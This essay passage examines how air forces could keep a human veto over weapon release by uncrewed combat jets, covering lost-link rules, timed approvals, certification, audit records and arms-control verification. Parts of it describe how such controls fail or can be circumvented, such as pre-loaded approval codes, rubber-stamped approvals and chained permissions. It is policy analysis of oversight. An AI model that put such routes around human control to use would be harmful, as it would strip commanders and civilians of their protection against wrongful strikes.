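The most revealing event for Russia is an accident in October 2024, when an S-70 Okhotnik came down near Kostiantynivka, in Ukrainian-held territory. Video and Ukrainian accounts indicate that a Russian fighter flying with it shot it down. Outside analysts inferred that the Russians had lost control of the aircraft and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The wreckage included parts of a guided glide bomb.

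If that reading is correct, Russia sent an armed uncrewed jet close to the front, and the jet failed to turn back when its operators lost control of it. That would be a failure of control over where the aircraft flew. The wreckage could not show who was supposed to approve dropping the bomb, or whether the jet could have dropped it without an order.

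## What could keep the veto in place under pressure?

Both armies in Ukraine gave up the power to cancel a strike in its last seconds because drones that depended on a radio link until impact usually missed. An air force that wants its jets to keep waiting for human permission to fire can try to reduce the disadvantage of waiting or make the requirement harder to remove. Most of the proposed safeguards do one or the other, and each has drawbacks.

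### Safeguards in the jet and on the screen

#### Holding fire when the link fails

A jet can follow a lost-link rule only if it can detect that the link is down. For example, the supervisor's radio could send a short signal every second. If the jet misses five in a row, it treats the link as lost and starts no new attack. A lower limit would make the jet react sooner, but it would also make it break off attacks during brief interference.

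If the jet must stop fighting when it loses contact with its supervisor, a cheap jammer could protect an enemy bomber almost as well as an escort fighter could. An air force can respond with better antennas, relay aircraft or a second supervisor, but these cost money. Letting the jet fight on alone costs nothing extra, so a commander short of equipment will be tempted to do that instead.

A hold-fire setting can also fail if someone lifts it unintentionally. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a case from 2003, after an American Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado. The US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. A tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired, hitting a US Navy F/A-18. The director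 either did not know the order would have this effect or had forgotten.

An uncrewed jet could have the same flaw. Suppose it loses its link while tracking a target, holds fire, and regains contact a minute later. If the software resumes what it was doing, the jet could fire a shot that nobody wants any more. It should discard the old approval and request a new one.

#### Limits on area, time and target type

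Before releasing a weapon, the software can compare the jet's position, the time and the target's label with limits that a commander set before take-off. The drawback is that the jet cannot attack an enemy who is just outside the permitted area or arrives a minute too late. The limit on target type is the weakest because it relies on the software's own identification. If the commander permits the jet to attack only enemy bombers, it will still attack an airliner that it has labelled as one.

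Suppose that friendly or civilian aircraft stray into a patrol box twice an hour, and that the software mistakes 1 in 100 of them for a permitted target. If the jet may fire without approval for an hour, 300 such patrols would lead to about six wrong attacks. If it may do so for only ten minutes, they would lead to about one. (The figures are illustrative.)

But a commander who needs an hour of cover could issue six ten-minute permissions in a row. The jet could then fire throughout the hour, and the expected number of wrong attacks would again be six. Short permissions help only if the commander looks at the area before each renewal and sometimes refuses.

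#### Fewer jets for each supervisor

Giving each supervisor fewer jets leaves more time for each decision but requires more supervisors. A hundred uncrewed jets in the air at once would need 20 supervisors at five jets each, or 50 at two each.

Combat losses can also leave each supervisor with too many jets. On the earlier figures for a long-range fight, three supervisors with two jets each can answer every request in time. If the enemy shoots down one supervisor and the other two take over that supervisor's jets, each has three and can no longer keep up. An air force could prevent this by having the extra jets hold fire or go home, but that would take aircraft out of a battle that was already going badly.

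#### Showing the evidence

A better display would show why the software classified a target as hostile, and any evidence against that classification. For example, it might show that the jet's radar last detected the aircraft three seconds ago, that the aircraft has not answered two identification queries, that the query equipment passed its last check, and that the aircraft's speed and height would also fit an airliner. The possible match with an airliner could give the pilot a reason to refuse. The equipment check would have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who did not know that their identification system was failing.

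Americans for Responsible Innovation wants interfaces that show the basis for a recommendation. It says operators also need training and a command culture in which questioning the machine is expected.

Such a display requires the jet to transmit more data, which may make the jet easier to detect, and it gives the pilot more to read. If the extra detail takes three seconds per request, eight requests take 24 seconds longer. Designers could save time by showing only the contradictions, but the software would then decide what counts as a contradiction. The evidence can also look stronger than it is. Four reassuring items may all come from one faulty radar, so the display needs to show how many independent sources there are.

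### A mission order that combines them

The following order is invented, but it uses the same distances and speeds as the earlier example of a long-range shot.

- Supervisor: one officer aboard a radar aircraft supervises two jets and has no other duties.
- Area and time: the jets may attack only over a stretch of sea 150 kilometres by 100, which civil aircraft may not enter, between 10:00 and 10:40.
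- Targets: they may propose attacks on military aircraft, but not on ships or anything on the ground.
- Approval: each approval covers one aircraft and lapses after 20 seconds.
- Display: every proposal comes with its evidence, the age of the data and any sign of faulty equipment.
- Lost link: a jet without contact starts no attack on an aircraft. It tries for three minutes to regain contact and then flies home.
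- Missiles: a jet may shoot at a missile coming towards it without asking, whether or not the link works.

At 10:12 one jet detects an aircraft 80 kilometres away, about 67 seconds before it reaches its launch distance. The software takes the first 20 seconds to identify the aircraft as hostile, then proposes a shot.

If the supervisor approved it 12 seconds later, the approval would lapse 15 seconds before the jet could use it. The supervisor therefore has a reason to wait, and uses the time to check the evidence and consult the radar crew. The supervisor gives approval 50 seconds after detection. The approval lasts until second 70, and the jet fires at second 67.

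If the enemy jams the link at second 40, the jet has no approval and holds fire. If the link fails at second 60, the jet still fires at second 67, and the supervisor cannot cancel during those seven seconds. If the target also turns away and the jet does not reach launch distance until second 75, the approval has lapsed and the jet holds fire. With a working link, the supervisor could have renewed the approval.

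| Decision | While the link works | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Where, when and against what the jets may fight | The commander decided before take-off | The commander's limits still apply |
| Whether to attack a particular aircraft | The supervisor | Nobody, so the jet starts no new attack |
| Whether to cancel an approved attack | The supervisor | Nobody, for up to 20 seconds |
| Whether to shoot at an incoming missile | The software, unless the supervisor switches this off | The software |
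| When to go home | The supervisor | The software, following the commander's rule |

Once the link drops, nobody is making decisions about the jet, but people's earlier decisions still bind it. Under the order, an approval to attack an aircraft can be no more than 20 seconds old when the jet fires. The permission to shoot at missiles may be 40 minutes old or more, which is easier to accept because a missile has nobody aboard.

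The order has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. If both jets each propose two attacks at the same moment, four checks at 12 seconds each would end at second 68, just too late for the last shot, and the first approvals would already have lapsed. The supervisor would have to let at least one target go or hand some of the work to a second officer. A commander who loses jets this way could change the 20 seconds to 20 minutes before the next flight, and the jet's safeguards would enforce the new figure just as strictly.

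### Do limits set in advance preserve control?

People who defend a 20-minute approval, or a patrol box, say the commander is still in control because a person carefully chose the area, the time and the targets. The Pentagon's directive gives them some support. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two ideas of human control in the directive. In the first, designers build control into the weapon beforehand, mainly by making it reliable and predictable. In the second, which the paper calls a "finger on the button", the weapon must stop or ask for more input if it cannot finish in time. A jet in a patrol box could satisfy both without contacting anybody.

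Supporters can also point out that requiring a fresh decision for every shot treats very different situations alike. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) accept that milder forms of control may be enough for certain defensive systems and for weapons used in very limited surroundings.

The argument against relying on the commander's judgement before take-off is that the facts keep changing once the jet is in the air. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch approach for this reason, calling it "deeply problematic" to the extent that it leaves a weapon free of human restraint after deployment, especially where there are civilians. ICRAC's *Working Paper #2* (2018) goes further and calls for a universal norm that a human must decide on each individual use of force.

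These positions differ less than they seem to, because both depend on what can change before the jet fires. Limits narrow enough that the commander would have approved every shot anyway preserve most of the control. But if the commander would have refused some of the shots, the jet cannot identify those shots from the limits alone.

### Buying, testing and updating

Because a commander can rewrite a mission order, some proposals rely on institutions that are harder to override during a battle.

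#### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require suppliers of military AI to show, before they win a contract, that their systems meet standards for robustness, human oversight, explainability and other qualities. Each system would come with a "model card", a standard document listing the system's training data, the gaps in that data, its known failures, the conditions in which it has been validated, and the uses for which it should not be fielded.

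The group's best example is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite pictures. Its first training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the US military used it to monitor refugees in Ukraine in 2022, it was of little use until engineers added images of Ukraine. Buyers would have learned of that gap from a model card.

Certification delays purchases and may favour large suppliers that can afford the paperwork. It would come too late for the first CCAs, which the US Air Force has already ordered, but it could still apply to later contracts for mission software. Its main weakness is that a certificate describes the version on sale, and engineers intend to keep changing the software.

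#### Testing whether operators refuse

Testers could check whether operators would refuse a bad shot by slipping wrong proposals into an exercise without warning, for instance by having the software label a friendly aircraft hostile. They would then count how many wrong proposals the operators refuse, and how many good ones.

A convincing result needs a large number of trials. If operators refuse 18 of 20 bad shots, their true refusal rate could be from about 68% to 99%, at 95% confidence. With 180 refusals out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%. But if only 2% of proposals are bad, as in the earlier example, 200 bad ones require 10,000 proposals. Testers could save time by making half of them bad, but the operators would soon become suspicious and look harder than they would in war. Most of these trials would therefore have to be run in simulators, which don't reproduce the fear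 of dying. Public accounts of the CCA flights mention no trial of this kind.

#### Recording each approval

A jet and its supervisor's display could record every proposed shot, the evidence on the screen, the supervisor's answer and the time it took. If a squadron's pilots approved 400 shots in a row at an average of one second each, their commander would know before an accident happened that the veto had become a formality.

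Records also have drawbacks. An enemy who recovers a crashed jet might learn from its records how it identifies targets. Pilots who expect investigators to study every refusal may approve doubtful shots to avoid criticism, while pilots who are more afraid of being blamed for a wrongful shot may refuse good ones. A record can also show how long a pilot looked at the evidence, but not whether the pilot understood it.

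#### Reviewing the weapon again after an update

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) describes three ways the United States reviews autonomous weapons. Lawyers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, senior officials ask whether it meets the Pentagon's policy, and testers measure what it can do. All three reviews draw on much the same evidence.

This arrangement is harder to maintain with software that learns from data. Retraining the software on recent data from the war usually makes it more useful, but even a small change to the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Wood and Hamilton note that testing can take longer than developing the next version. If tests take six weeks and a new version appears every two weeks, three newer versions exist by the time the first passes. An air force must then fly old software, fly untested software or stop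 updating.

Wood and Hamilton oppose shortening the reviews. They would instead place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies during development, so that fewer problems are found at the end. The advisers would help only when the company asked and would add no oversight. That makes the idea attractive to industry, but a company with something to hide could choose not to ask. The final tests would also remain, so the proposal might shorten the delay without removing it.

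Keeping the rule against unapproved firing in a separate component would make the veto quick to retest after a software update. The longer tests would still be necessary to check that the new version labels targets correctly.

### What auditors found in October 2026

Institutional safeguards need people to carry them out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers ten projects, each from a different part of the department.

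AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian news report, describes several Pentagon AI projects, including sensors that detect drones for an armoured vehicle, target recognition for uncrewed boats, and a system called CHAOS that is meant to let air and sea drones from different makers operate together. None of the projects it names is a combat aircraft.

Officials answered the auditors' questions between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

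- Six of the ten had identified risks in using their project in operations, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's responsible AI tenets, six principles from 2021 that cover matters such as oversight and testing.
- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any.
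- Nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance.

The GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. But the officials were describing their own work, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The three who did not know about monitoring matter most to the veto, because without monitoring nobody would notice that operators had stopped refusing anything.

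The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest while its parent office was being reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. A council meant to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

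Three people for 378 projects is one for every 126. That ratio slightly overstates the shortage because, according to the GAO, the services and agencies carry out most of the plan themselves, and senior officials elsewhere approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Still, a department that cannot fill seven posts would struggle to certify every system before purchase and review it again after every update.

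The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. It also has leeway to ignore the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. In a January speech, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

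### Why outsiders cannot see the veto

A rival air force has no access to these tests and records. Its beliefs matter because, if it fears that its opponent has given up the veto, it has a reason to give up its own.

Arms inspectors have solved similar problems by measuring something physical. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, see no equivalent for AI. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet good enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

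Restrictions on equipment do not help much, because a jet that needs approval to fire can have the same chips, radios and missiles as one that does not. The difference may be one software setting that engineers can change after an inspection. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring.

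In one respect, the veto is easier to inspect than AI in general. Inspectors would need to check only one rule, that no weapon leaves the aircraft without a person's approval, rather than understand how the software identifies a target. Engineers could keep the part that enforces this rule small and separate from the rest of the system. They could even build the rule into the weapon-release circuit, which would stay disconnected until it received a secret code sent with each approval. A software update alone could not defeat this safeguard, but an air force could do so by loading a supply of codes into the jet before take-off.

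### Proof after the fact

Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that secure records can help prove that a person controlled an attack. Inspectors would then examine what happened in a particular strike instead of what the aircraft might do.

One such scheme could work like this:

1. For each attack, the jet and the control station record the sensor data, the supervisor's display and the approval.
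2. A computer reduces the record to a short code, a kind of fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the record.
3. The air force deposits the code with an international body straight away. The code reveals nothing about the attack.
4. If another government later alleges that the jet fired by itself, the air force shows inspectors the full record, and they check that it still produces the same code.

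The scheme protects most military secrets and makes it hard to invent an approval afterwards. But an air force could have an officer press "approve" for every shot without looking, and the records would still be genuine. It could also refuse to open the records, claim that the enemy had destroyed them, or stop depositing codes once a war began. Refusal would look suspicious, but that may matter little to a government already at war.

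Critics doubt that governments would accept even this much. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) reports two common objections: states will never let foreigners inspect their weapons' software, and such code can be very hard to read, especially if disguised. Examining records after the fact avoids most of the second problem but only part of the first. The ICRAC paper argues that strong compliance measures are needed because the line is easy to cross and crossing it may bring military advantages. It also suggests that narrow, clearly defined exceptions would not be especially hard to verify, which would help with a rule like the one on missiles in the mission order.

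Without an agreed record, the way a weapon was used can be disputed, as happened with the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that one had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have such technology, according to an article in Lawfare. The article describes the difficulty of verifying how such weapons are used as a major obstacle to restricting them. Sauer nonetheless thinks a binding duty to keep human control is feasible.

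### Declarations and incident channels

Governments that cannot agree on inspection can still exchange promises and information. Fujimoto and Benz call such exchanges confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They think it may be too early for full arms control on AI.

Two air forces could each declare that a person approves every attack on a crewed aircraft. Such a declaration is easy to fake, but it can help if it changes what the other side expects. In the middle case of the earlier model, an air force delegates if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its opponent will. A declaration that lowers its estimate from 40% to 25% would therefore be enough for it to keep the veto. Discovering a single lie could raise the estimate well above 40%, and might discredit later declarations too.

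If an air force announced that its aircraft hold fire when they lose contact with their operators, it would invite jamming. It could instead promise human approval of each target and keep its lost-link rule secret, but a rival would then wonder whether the promise still held under jamming.

An incident channel is a direct line between two governments or their armed forces for explaining dangerous events quickly. If an uncrewed jet shoots down a foreign patrol aircraft, the government operating the jet could call within minutes, say that it was a mistake and order its other jets home. The channel does not preserve the veto, but it makes a failure of the veto less likely to start a war. The call is credible only if the government can quickly find out whether a person approved the shot, so good records would help too. Without them, the official making the call may not know why the jet fired.
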